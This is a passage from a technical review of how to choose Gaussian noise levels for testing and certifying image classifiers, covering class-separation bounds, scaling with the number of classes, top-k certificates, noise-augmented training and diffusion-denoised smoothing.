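3. They found the point of the hull closest to x and measured its distance from x.

The smallest such distance over all pictures and classes is R*. If the point at that distance still shows the class of x, a robust classifier has to bend its boundary around it. If the point shows the other class, or nothing recognisable, training a network to give x's label to everything within R* or more of x teaches it some wrong labels. Because of this label noise, they regard R* as an upper limit for training perturbations.

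| Dataset | ε_min in L2 | R* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.79 | 0.26 |

R* is stricter than half the separation only for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although Kienitz and colleagues state the result for common benchmarks in general. The SVHN values are uncertain, because another table in the paper lists them as 1.00 and 0.53. On CIFAR-10, 132 of the 450,000 hull points are less than 1.38 from their picture, so R* is again a minimum determined by a few pictures.

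Whether those 132 points count as label noise is a matter of judgement. Kienitz and colleagues inspected them and found that most were strongly blurred versions of the original pictures, with no clearly recognisable object. Even so, four robust networks for which they give figures assigned 79% to 94% of the points to the original's class, usually with reduced confidence. With ordinary training instead, the same networks did so for only 50% to 62%.

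The training experiments gave mixed results. Adding the 132 points to the CIFAR-10 training set had no measurable effect. The researchers then added 26,608 points, each less than half as far from its original picture as that picture's nearest neighbour in another class. When these points had the label of the original picture, accuracy on clean test pictures fell, as the theory predicts. But accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.0% under Gaussian noise, and also rose under the three other kinds of noise tested. Accuracy fell under most kinds of blur, for example from 69.1% to 64.7% for defocus. When the points had the label of the other class, clean accuracy improved on CIFAR-10 but fell on SVHN.

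These experiments used specially constructed blurry pictures, so they are weak evidence about random noise of length R*. Siedel and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their uniform training noise of 0.02 has a length of 0.64, slightly above R*, and the network trained with it reached 91.9% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 91.7% without noise. At 0.05 the noise has a length of 1.6, nearly three times R*, and clean accuracy was still 90.4%. R* does not limit the length of random training noise, though it may limit perturbations that an adversary chooses during training.

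### Noise levels without class separation

In their 2023 paper, Siedel and colleagues mention the earlier metric but no longer take noise levels from class separation, setting them by hand instead. One set covers nine norms at ten strengths each, chosen so that a normally trained network loses a substantial and comparable amount of accuracy. The other contains six kinds of noise that they judged barely perceptible on a small sample of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the second set's L∞ limit is 0.01, about a tenth of ε_min.

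Even this faint noise raised the error rate of a normally trained network on CIFAR-10 from 5.4% on clean images to about 6.3%, a relative increase of 17%. On CIFAR-100 the relative increase was 12%, and it fell to about zero after training with almost any kind of noise, except noise that changes only a few coordinates. These increases are relative to the error rate, whereas MSCR is relative to accuracy, so the two can't be compared directly. The faint noise has a simpler justification than ε_min, because people can hardly see it.

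*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for measuring accuracy over a range of adversarial perturbation sizes instead of at a single size. The CIFAR-10 results for MSCR support doing the same for noise, because the most accurate of the five networks changes with the test noise.

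## How the noise level should change with the number of classes

Noise can change a classifier's answer to any of nine other classes on CIFAR-10 and any of 999 on ImageNet. Each extra class adds a boundary that the noise may cross, so a classifier with more classes may change its answer more often, even if its nearest boundary is at the same distance r. But the usable noise level falls only slowly as the number of classes grows, and it depends more on how close the nearest few classes are.

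### A model with K − 1 flat boundaries

Suppose a classifier has K classes, and a flat boundary separates the input from each of the other K − 1. All these boundaries are at distance r, in perpendicular directions. The noise moves the input independently along each direction, with a standard deviation of σ, so the input stays on the near side of any one boundary with probability Φ(r/σ). The label survives if the noise crosses none of them:

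$$P(\text{label unchanged}) = \Phi(r/\sigma)^{K-1}.$$

A tester who wants 90% of noisy copies to keep their label can solve this for σ:

| Classes K | Flip rate allowed per boundary | Largest σ, perpendicular boundaries | Largest σ, equally spaced pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.78r | 0.78r |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.44r | 0.47r |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.33r | 0.36r |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.27r | 0.31r |

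As K rises from 2 to 1,000, the flip rate allowed per boundary falls almost a thousandfold, but r/σ only has to rise from 1.28 to 3.7 because the tail of the Gaussian curve drops so steeply. For large K, r/σ grows like √(2 ln K), so the largest usable σ shrinks roughly as 1/√(log K). Going from two classes to ten lowers this σ by 44%, and going from ten to 1,000 lowers it by another 39%.

For flat boundaries in any directions at distance r or more, the total flip rate is at most (K − 1)Φ(−r/σ). Using this limit instead of assuming perpendicular directions changes the values of σ by less than 1%. Boundaries in similar directions allow stronger noise, because a single noise vector then tends to cross several of them or none. As an example, the last column uses a classifier that returns the class of the nearest of K pictures, every two of them 2r apart. The directions to the boundaries are then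 60 degrees apart instead of 90.

Extra boundaries also make a weakness easier to find. At r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, about 3 noisy copies in 10 million change class with one boundary, compared with about 3 in 10,000 with 999 perpendicular boundaries. A tester looking for any nearby boundary can therefore use weaker noise when many classes are close.

With many classes, the tester cannot convert the total flip rate into a distance using the formula for one boundary. If 999 boundaries, each 3.7σ away, together flip 10% of the copies, that formula gives 1.28σ as the distance to the nearest one. The tester can get the correct distance by counting the flips into each class separately. Each class receives about 0.01% of the copies in this example, so measuring its share takes tens of thousands of copies.

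### Most classes are too far away to matter

Real classes are not all equally near. A photograph of a husky may be close to the boundary with "malamute" and very far from the boundary with "teapot". If r_k is the distance to the flat boundary with class k, then

$$\text{flip rate} \le \sum_{k} \Phi(-r_k/\sigma),$$

where the sum runs over all the other classes. A class farther away than 4σ adds at most 0.003%, so even a thousand such classes add only about 3%.

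Suppose one of 999 other classes is at distance r and the rest are at 2r. The largest σ that keeps 90% of answers unchanged is then 0.53r, about twice the 0.27r when all 999 are at distance r. If the rest are at 3r, the largest σ is 0.73r, close to the 0.78r for a single boundary. In both cases, a tester who reduced σ because the dataset has 1,000 labels would use much weaker noise than necessary.

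The number of labels is also a poor guide to how close the classes are. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a dataset's classes separate in the features that a trained network computes from the pictures. In CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species with a reputation for fine distinctions, they found 46 species that separate about as well as the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

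They also measured separation after adding Gaussian noise to the pictures. The classes in NABirds, another bird dataset, were better separated than those in datasets of aircraft, cars and food when the noise was weak, but worse separated when it was strong. Classes that differ in fine detail may therefore need a lower σ than classes that differ in overall shape, even if both datasets have the same number of classes.

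### A ceiling on boundary distance for any classifier

In the model above, r stays fixed as K grows. But with more classes in the same space, each has a smaller region, and its pictures may be a shorter distance from a boundary. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a limit on this distance that holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundaries.

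They assume that a generator g produces the pictures. It takes a list of independent Gaussian numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and turns it into a picture. In the simplest case g leaves distances unchanged. Theorem 1 then states that the share of pictures with a boundary within distance η is at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\Phi(a_i+\eta)-\Phi(a_i)\Big), \qquad a_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

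where p_i is the share of pictures that the classifier puts in class i.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For each class i, the other classes together form a region with probability 1 − p_i. Enlarging this region by η in every direction covers every picture of class i that is within η of a boundary. Among all regions of the same probability, a half-space gains the least probability from this enlargement, and its gain is Φ(a_i + η) − Φ(a_i). Adding up these gains for all classes gives the theorem.

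If all K classes have equal shares, setting the sum to one half gives a ceiling on the median boundary distance:

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2K}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right).$$

| Classes K | Ceiling on the median distance | Ceiling on the mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These distances are in standard deviations of one Gaussian number, not in pixel values. For large K the ceiling on the median also shrinks as 1/√(log K), because a class with a small share has to lie far into the Gaussian tail, where density falls so quickly that most of its pictures are just inside the boundary. Two classes can reach the ceiling by dividing the space in half, but three or more cannot quite reach it, because that many half-spaces cannot fill the space without overlapping.

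Real generators change distances. If a step of length η in the Gaussian numbers moves the picture by at most Lη, the ceilings are L times as high in picture space. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues compared the ceilings with measured distances, using a network that generates CIFAR-10 pictures from 100 Gaussian numbers. For ten classes, the theorem implies that the distance to a boundary is at most 1.6% of the typical length of the vector of 100 numbers for at least a quarter of the pictures. The measured figures for three classifiers were 0.25%, 0.30% and 0.36%, the last for an adversarially trained network. The gap was wider in picture space, where the ceiling was 10% of a picture's length and the figure for the adversarially trained network was 0.2%. Part of that gap may come from a cautious estimate of L.

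The theorem is about the worst-case change, so it limits r, not the flip rate under random noise. The tested networks were far below the ceiling for ten classes, so a lower ceiling for 1,000 classes would not necessarily bring a real network's boundaries any closer.

An earlier result seemed to suggest the opposite. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues published a theorem that relates the boundary distance along random directions to r. For linear classifiers, it holds with probability 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, where the user chooses δ. The 2018 paper contrasts this probability, which falls as K grows, with the new theorem, under which errors become easier to find with more classes.

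The conflict comes from how the proof combines the classes. The proof needs only the nearest class to show that a random perturbation of a certain length changes the label, so this half of the result does not weaken as the number of classes, K, grows. Showing that a shorter perturbation leaves the label unchanged requires ruling out every other class, which the proof does by adding up K small chances of failure. If extra classes create more ways to fail, we would expect this guarantee of stability to weaken as K grows.

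### Random noise on K equal regions

Mathematicians have studied a closely related question about random noise itself. Draw two Gaussian points X and Y whose matching coordinates have correlation ρ. The noise stability of a partition is the probability that both points fall in the same region. If X is a picture drawn from the Gaussian distribution, then a noisy copy of X at noise level σ, shrunk slightly so that its spread matches that of X, is such a point Y with

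$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

Noise stability is therefore the share of noisy copies that keep their label, apart from the effect of shrinking the copies. The goal is to divide space into K equal regions so that as many noisy copies as possible keep their label.

Borell showed in 1985 that the best boundary between two equal regions is a plane through the centre, which gives a flip rate of arctan(σ)/π. For larger K, Isaksson and Mossel conjectured that the best regions are formed by placing K equally spaced points around the centre and assigning everything to its nearest point. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) lists this as the Standard Simplex Conjecture. The conjecture implies another, by Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell, that in an election with K candidates, choosing the one with the most votes is the method least sensitive to random errors in the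 ballots, provided no single voter has much influence.

Borell's result also gives a limit for larger K without the conjecture, because no region can be more stable than a half-space of the same probability. With a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K), the flip rate for K equal regions is at least

$$\frac{K}{2\pi}\int_0^{\arctan\sigma} e^{-a^2/(1+\cos t)}\,dt.$$

The table gives the largest σ at which 90% of copies can keep their label, first by this limit and then for the conjectured best regions:

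| Classes K | Limit for any equal regions | Regions around equally spaced points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

These values are also relative to data with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, so they are not suitable as pixel noise levels. As in the other calculations, the usable σ declines slowly, falling by about half between ten classes and 1,000. This calculation includes both the additional boundaries and the smaller regions that come with extra classes.

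The conjecture was still open for K above two in *Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications* (2009). *Euclidean Partitions Optimizing Noise Stability* (2012) proves it for three regions when ρ is positive but small, and *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations* (2020) deals with the matching case for elections. A small ρ means very strong noise. For example, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to σ of about 10, whereas the σ of 0.12 in the table corresponds to ρ = 0.993. These proofs therefore don't cover the noise levels a tester would use. *Hyperstable Sets with Voting and Algorithmic Hardness Applications* (2022) still described the general question for more than two equal parts as unsolved.

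The conjecture also fails for classes of different sizes. Heilman, Mossel and Neeman (2014), in *Standard Simplices and Pluralities are Not the Most Noise Stable*, proved that for three or more regions of unequal probability, the most stable partition is never a shifted copy of the equally spaced one. Few real datasets have classes in exactly equal proportions, so the last column of the table is a guide to the trend rather than a target for a particular dataset.

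### Experiments that vary the number of classes

Three groups have compared the robustness of networks trained with different numbers of classes. They used attacks rather than random noise, so their results concern the boundary distance r, not the flip rate.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained networks on the first few classes of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, then added the remaining classes in order. They used ordinary training and four kinds of attack. They attacked only pictures the network had labelled correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy would not affect the comparison. Robustness tended to fall as the number of classes grew, with what they call "stochastic effects".

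Their experiment changes other things besides K. Each added class enlarges the training set, and the classes are always added in the same order. The first two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars, look quite different, while cats and dogs are both included only once K reaches six. Some of the decline may therefore come from adding similar classes.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks on MNIST, one for each number of digits from two to ten. They did this once with all the pictures and once with a fixed total of 10,000, divided equally among the digits, to control for the total amount of data. They chose MNIST partly because clean accuracy stays similar as digits are added. In both versions, robustness to a simple one-step attack fell as the number of digits grew. However, the fixed total gave each digit 5,000 pictures when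 there were two digits and 1,000 when there were ten, so the number of examples per class still changed.

The most careful of the three designs keeps the question the same and changes only the labels used in training. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, proceeded as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. They put the ten classes in a random order and chose the first as the target, for example "dog".
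2. They trained one network to tell dogs from everything else, another to tell apart dogs, the second class and everything else, and so on up to all ten classes. All the networks saw the same pictures and used adversarial training.
3. They attacked each network and counted an attack as successful only if it turned a dog into something else or something else into a dog.
4. They repeated the experiment for 20 random orders of the classes.

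Networks with more labels were less robust. Merging ten labels into six made little difference, but merging them into four or two clearly improved robustness. With ordinary training and no attack, extra labels slightly improved accuracy on the same question.

This experiment does not count attacks that turn a cat into a truck, so the decline cannot come from boundaries between the other classes. The decline shows that training with more labels can bring the boundary around dogs closer. The model with K − 1 boundaries describes a separate effect, in which existing boundaries stay in place and new ones are added. Adding classes to a real classifier may cause both effects.

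Qian and colleagues then built a ten-class classifier from ten yes-or-no networks, one for each class. Under attacks of length up to 0.5, it correctly classified 63.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 61.5% for a single network of the same type (ResNet-18). The gain was larger for a smaller type of network, from 47.4% to 55.4%. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of classes, because the combined classifier still has ten possible answers and uses ten networks instead of one. Their analysis also suggests that the ten networks are sensitive to different directions, which makes it harder for a gradient-based attack to find an effective perturbation.

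Keeping K fixed and changing the classes can have a larger effect than changing K. Cui and colleagues took three sets of 50 bird species from CUB-200 and trained the same kind of network on each. They then used an attack to estimate the shortest perturbation that changed each label, as a share of the picture's length:

| 50 species | Mean perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Close together | 0.95% |
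| Chosen at random | 1.59% |
| Far apart | 2.16% |

The boundaries were 2.3 times as far away for the well-separated species as for the similar ones. In the K − 1 boundary model, going from ten classes to 1,000 lowers the usable σ by a factor of only 1.6.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with three sets of 11 classes, each with the same amount of training data. Networks were least robust when the classes were 11 photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, more robust for 11 ordinary ImageNet categories, and most robust for random pictures whose classes differed only in their range of brightness.

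### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not isolate the effect

Comparing published results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is not enough to show the effect of K. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 56.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 48.0% on CIFAR-10 with a single noise level of σ = 1.0. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that extra classes help.

But ImageNet pictures are also larger, and enlarging a picture from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels lets an ideal observer tolerate seven times the noise, much more than the factor of 1.6 that the model predicts for a hundredfold increase in classes. No simple formula can correct the comparison, because ImageNet pictures are not just enlarged small ones, and the two datasets also differ in training data and in how similar their classes are.

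A better comparison uses the same pictures with two sets of labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine labels that belong to 20 broader groups. A tester can run one network on noisy copies of the pictures and measure both the rate at which the fine label changes and the rate at which the group changes. The second rate can't be higher than the first, and the difference is the rate of flips between closely related classes. Retraining the network on the 20 broad labels would show whether the boundaries also move, as they did in the experiment by Qian's group.

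### Certificates with many classes

The usual shortcut, p_B = 1 − p_A, does not depend on the number of classes and requires the top class to have a majority of the votes. With many classes, the top class can be far ahead of the runner-up without having a majority.

Suppose "husky" gets 40% of the votes and no other class gets more than 5%. The formula that includes the runner-up gives

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.40)-\Phi^{-1}(0.05)\right)=0.70\,\sigma,$$

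while the usual shortcut leads to an abstention. This division of the votes needs at least 13 classes. With ten classes, some runner-up must get at least 6.7%, and the radius is at most 0.62σ.

To use the fuller formula, the tester needs an upper limit on the share of every other class at once. One safe method divides the permitted error of 0.1% equally among all the classes. With 1,000 classes and 100,000 noisy copies, this lowers the radius in the example only slightly, from 0.70σ to 0.67σ.

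The choice of formula affects how much noise is usable. The next table returns to K pictures that are all 2r apart, with a base classifier that returns the class of the nearest one. The true boundary distance at each picture is r for every K, and the table assumes exact vote shares:

| σ | K | Winner's share | R from the shortcut | R using the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25r | 10 | 99.97% | 0.87r | 0.93r |
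| 0.5r | 10 | 88% | 0.58r | 0.84r |
| 1.0r | 10 | 48% | none | 0.76r |
| 0.25r | 1,000 | 98.8% | 0.56r | 0.81r |
| 0.5r | 1,000 | 35% | none | 0.71r |
| 1.0r | 1,000 | 4% | none | 0.68r |

The shortcut stops giving certificates at a σ of about 0.96r with ten classes and 0.44r with 1,000. If the runner-up's share is used instead, the radius falls only slightly as the noise grows, even when the winner has 4% of the votes. The shortcut therefore accounts for much of the apparent need for weaker noise with many classes.

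This example favours the fuller formula because the losing votes spread evenly over all the other classes. When a single runner-up gets most of them, as Cohen and colleagues usually found, the two formulas nearly agree. Before deciding to lower σ, the tester can check the vote counts for a small sample of pictures to see which situation applies.

### Certifying a short list of answers

When two classes are hard to tell apart, the winner's lead may be too small for a useful certificate. Suppose "husky" gets 40% of the votes, "malamute" 30% and every other class at most 5%. The certified radius for "husky" is only 0.14σ, even with the fuller formula. A top-k certificate gives the weaker guarantee that "husky" remains among the k classes with the most votes.

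For "husky" to leave the top two, two other classes must overtake it, and at least one of them must start with at most 5%. The certified radius for staying in the top two is therefore 0.70σ, the same as if "malamute" were not a competitor. For the top k, the k-th largest share among the other classes replaces p_B in the formula.

A version of the shortcut also exists for top-k certificates. No more than k classes can each have more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes, so a class with a larger share than that must be in the top k. This gives

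$$R_k=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{k+1}\right)\right).$$

For k = 1 this is the usual formula. For k = 5, a class with 40% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.71σ without estimating the other classes' shares. Any class with more than one sixth of the votes can get a certificate with k = 5.

Top-k certificates make stronger noise usable, but only for a system that can work with several candidate answers, such as one that shows a person five possible species. They guarantee only that the correct class is among the top k answers, so their certified accuracies are not comparable with ordinary top-1 accuracies.

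### Label lists chosen at test time

Some classifiers have no fixed number of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture matches any piece of text, so a user can supply a list of labels and take the one with the highest score. The flip rate can therefore change with the list, even when the network and the noise stay the same.

If each label's score does not depend on the other labels in the list, adding labels can only take votes away from the existing ones. A noisy copy classified as "frog" with a list of 1,000 labels is also classified as "frog" with any shorter list that includes that label. The flip rate on the long list is therefore an upper limit for those shorter lists. A test on a short list does not give an upper limit for a longer one.

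A certified radius from the shortcut formula also remains valid when other labels are removed, because removing them can only increase the winner's share. A certificate that uses the runner-up's share may become invalid, because all the votes for the removed labels can go to the runner-up. In the example with 40% for "husky" and at most 5% for any other label, cutting the list to "husky" and "malamute" could give "malamute" 60% of the votes.

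## How training and denoising change the usable noise level

The noise level a classifier can tolerate depends on its training as well as on the images it classifies. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks lost much of their accuracy under faint noise that hardly affected people, but networks trained on that kind of noise did better than people. An engineer can recover much of the lost accuracy by training the classifier on noisy images or by removing the noise before the classifier runs.

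### Why a classifier trained on clean pictures fails

Ordinary training does not constrain a network's output on noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, noisy copies at σ = 0.25 are far from the original, in a part of the space with no training pictures. The early layers of an image network also tend to respond to brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, which mark edges. Noise at σ = 0.25 adds a random difference with a standard deviation of 0.35 between any two neighbours, which is larger than the difference across most real edges in a photograph. Averaging 16 neighbouring pixels would cut the noise to a quarter, but training on clean pictures does not reward averaging, which loses fine detail.

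*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied randomized smoothing to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25. The smoothed classifier labeled 10% of pictures correctly, no better than guessing, and 7% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. One would expect these figures from a network that gives almost every noisy picture the same label, because its answers would be very stable but right for only one class in ten.

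### Training on noisy pictures

Training with noise means adding fresh Gaussian noise to each picture every time the network trains on it, while keeping the original label. The network then learns which class is most likely given a noisy picture, as smoothing requires. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained with and without noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. Accuracy dropped severely at a lower smoothing noise level σ in the networks trained without noise than in those trained with it.

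Noise-trained networks were also harder to attack even when they weren't smoothed. At low noise levels, they withstood attacks about as well as the smoothed classifiers did, although the researchers had to use a different attack for each. So if a tester finds few flips in a noise-trained network, an ordinary network of the same design may not do as well.

Strong training noise has a cost, and Gao and colleagues proved one reason for it. Noisy copies of different training pictures can land in the same place, where they compete. With Gaussian noise, a training picture x can keep a label that no other picture shares only if

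$$\sum_{x' \neq x} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \le 1,$$

where the sum runs over all the other training pictures. Once σ is too large for every picture to meet this condition, some ways of labelling the training set become impossible to learn.

This is a worst case over all possible labellings, and it explains little of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels are at least 2.75 apart, so the 45,000 pictures from other classes cannot outweigh a picture's own copies unless σ exceeds about 0.59. Accuracy already falls at σ = 0.25, where the loss more likely comes from what real networks learn and how well they generalise to new pictures.

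### Whether training noise should match test noise

A smoothed classifier has two noise levels, one for training the base classifier and one for the noisy copies it votes on (the smoothing noise). Most researchers set them equal. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested matched and unmatched levels in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, using a small CIFAR-10 network and 1,000 noisy copies per picture. With matched levels, less noise gave higher accuracy but smaller certified radii. They found the same trade-off when they fixed the training noise at 0.5 and varied only the smoothing noise. They expect a network trained at a single level to work well only when the smoothing noise is close to that level.

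Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, found that the best noise level for training often differed from the level used for smoothing. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each one at many levels. Some training noise was always better than none. They measured only the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images, so the best training level for a large certified radius could be different.

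Siedel and colleagues found that the best training noise was higher than the test noise when the test noise was low, and lower when it was high. However, the gain on clean pictures from training with faint noise was not statistically significant. Results for nearly matched and exactly matched levels differed by less than one percentage point. These results are for single noisy pictures, not majority votes.

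An alternative is to train on a range of noise levels. Hase and colleagues drew a new level between 0 and 1 for each picture, so that one network could work with many values of σ. Comparing noise levels this way takes much less computation than training a separate network for each candidate σ.

### When training noise helps and when it harms

Pal and Sulam also proved that training noise is not always useful. They assumed that training finds the best possible classifier for noisy inputs. Under this assumption, how often the smoothed classifier is wrong depends on the "interference distance", which is how far apart the separate regions of a class are.

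They illustrate this with points on a line. For a numerical example, suppose class 1 fills two intervals of length 1 with a gap of 0.4 between them, and everything else is class 0. Smoothing adds uniform noise of up to 2.1 in either direction, so the votes come from a window 4.2 wide. Class 1 fills at most 2.0 of that window, or 48%. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 0 everywhere and is wrong on both intervals.

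If the base classifier trains with uniform noise of up to 0.5, most noisy points that land in the gap come from class 1, so the classifier assigns the gap to class 1. The class 1 region is now 2.4 wide, and class 1 gets 57% of the votes at its centre. The smoothed classifier is right on both intervals and wrong only in the gap. If the gap were wider than 0.5, the same training noise would not fill it, and the smoothed classifier would again never predict class 1.

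Training with noise does harm when the regions are isolated. Pal and Sulam proved this for balls that are farther apart than the noise can reach. Training with noise shrinks each ball, and smoothing shrinks it further.

They take the benefit of noise training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a sign that regions of the same class are close together in real data. A simpler explanation may be that a real network trained on clean images has had no examples in the parts of the space where the noisy copies fall, so noise training would help it even if its class regions were far apart. Their theory leaves this out because it compares noise training with a classifier that is already right throughout the space.

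### Removing the noise first

Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it, so the base classifier f is the two together. The smoothing theorem holds for any f, so a poor denoiser can reduce accuracy without invalidating the certificate.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level σ and compared two training objectives. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised picture and the clean one. The other trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives both pictures the same label, and this worked better on CIFAR-10. The second objective requires access to the classifier's internals, but if these are unavailable, other networks can stand in for the classifier during training. They used this approach to certify commercial image-recognition services from four companies.

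At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 from 7% to 56%, or to 45% with stand-in networks. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Classifiers trained with noise still did better in the same comparison, reaching 59% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet.

### Matching σ to a diffusion time step

Diffusion models work much better as denoisers. They learn to remove any amount of noise, from almost none to enough to hide nearly the whole picture. A time step t specifies how much noise to remove. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a ready-made diffusion model and classifier without training either.

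Smoothing adds noise to the picture x and leaves the picture's own contrast alone. A diffusion model trains on pictures of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. Dividing by √α_t gives the original picture plus noise, and the noise level matches σ when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

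The method finds the t that satisfies this equation, multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result.

The pixel scale needs care here. These diffusion models use values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.5 on the model's scale. The last column below uses a schedule that Carlini and colleagues give as an example:

| σ, pixels from 0 to 1 | σ on the model's scale | α_t | Time step, as a share of the schedule |
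|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | about 50% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | about 70% |

Using 0.25 directly in the equation would select a time step for half the actual noise. A certified radius calculated on the model's scale also has to be halved.

To find out why diffusion models do so well, Carlini and colleagues trained seven of them on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They then measured a ready-made classifier's accuracy on single denoised pictures. Six of the seven are shown here, with accuracy in per cent:

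| Noise in the denoiser's training | Test at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| anything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A denoiser trained at one noise level fails at others, even when the test noise is weaker. Training on several levels gives better results at each one than training on that level alone, so for denoisers, a broad range that includes the test noise works better than an exact match.

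A diffusion model can also remove noise gradually over many steps. Usually, each step adds a little fresh noise, and the final picture is sharp but may contain details that were not in the original. A single step gives a blurrier picture, but ready-made classifiers recognise it more often. Extra steps can still improve accuracy if they add no fresh noise. With one such method, 18 steps raised one classifier's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%, and a stronger classifier's from 50.8% to 54.0%.

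### Certified accuracy before and after

The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at fixed noise levels. The 2019 column is for the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues, and the 2022 column is for the ready-made denoiser and classifier that Carlini and colleagues combined. The 2025 column is from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, in which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues also trained the classifier on denoised pictures.

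| σ | Radius | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 67 | 82.8 | not tested |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 49 | 71.1 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 0 | 57 | 77.1 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 37 | 54.3 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 29 | 38.1 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 44 | 60.0 | 68 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 19 | 29.5 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 12 | 13.1 | 29 |

The noise level usable at a given accuracy on ImageNet at least doubled between 2019 and 2022. The 2022 classifier was more accurate at σ = 0.5 than the 2019 one at σ = 0.25, and more accurate at σ = 1.0 than the 2019 one at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 method reached 77.0% accuracy at σ = 0.5, the same as the 2019 method at σ = 0.25. But at σ = 1.0 it reached only 49.5%, compared with 47% for the 2019 method.

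Part of this progress comes from better classifiers and more training data. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) controlled for this on CIFAR-10 by using the same pretrained classifier for noise training and for diffusion denoising. At a radius of 0, accuracy rose from 87.0% with noise training to 89.5% with denoising at σ = 0.25, from 69.9% to 75.3% at σ = 0.5, and from 42.2% to 48.6% at σ = 1.0. Noise training that also rewards consistent answers across noisy copies was slightly better than the unmodified denoiser at σ = 1.0 for radii of 1.0 and above.

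The classifier behind the denoiser matters more as the noise increases. Jeong and Shin used the same ImageNet diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues but a smaller classifier. On clean pictures, the two classifiers' accuracy differed by only 3.4 percentage points (85.2% against 88.6%). After smoothing, the gap was 4 points at σ = 0.25, 11 at σ = 0.5 and 29 at σ = 1.0, where the smaller classifier classified only 30.6% of pictures correctly. The test pictures may have differed, but a 29-point gap is too large for that to be the main cause.

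A likely reason is that the denoised picture is never quite the original. If ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise ε, the denoised picture is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}),$$

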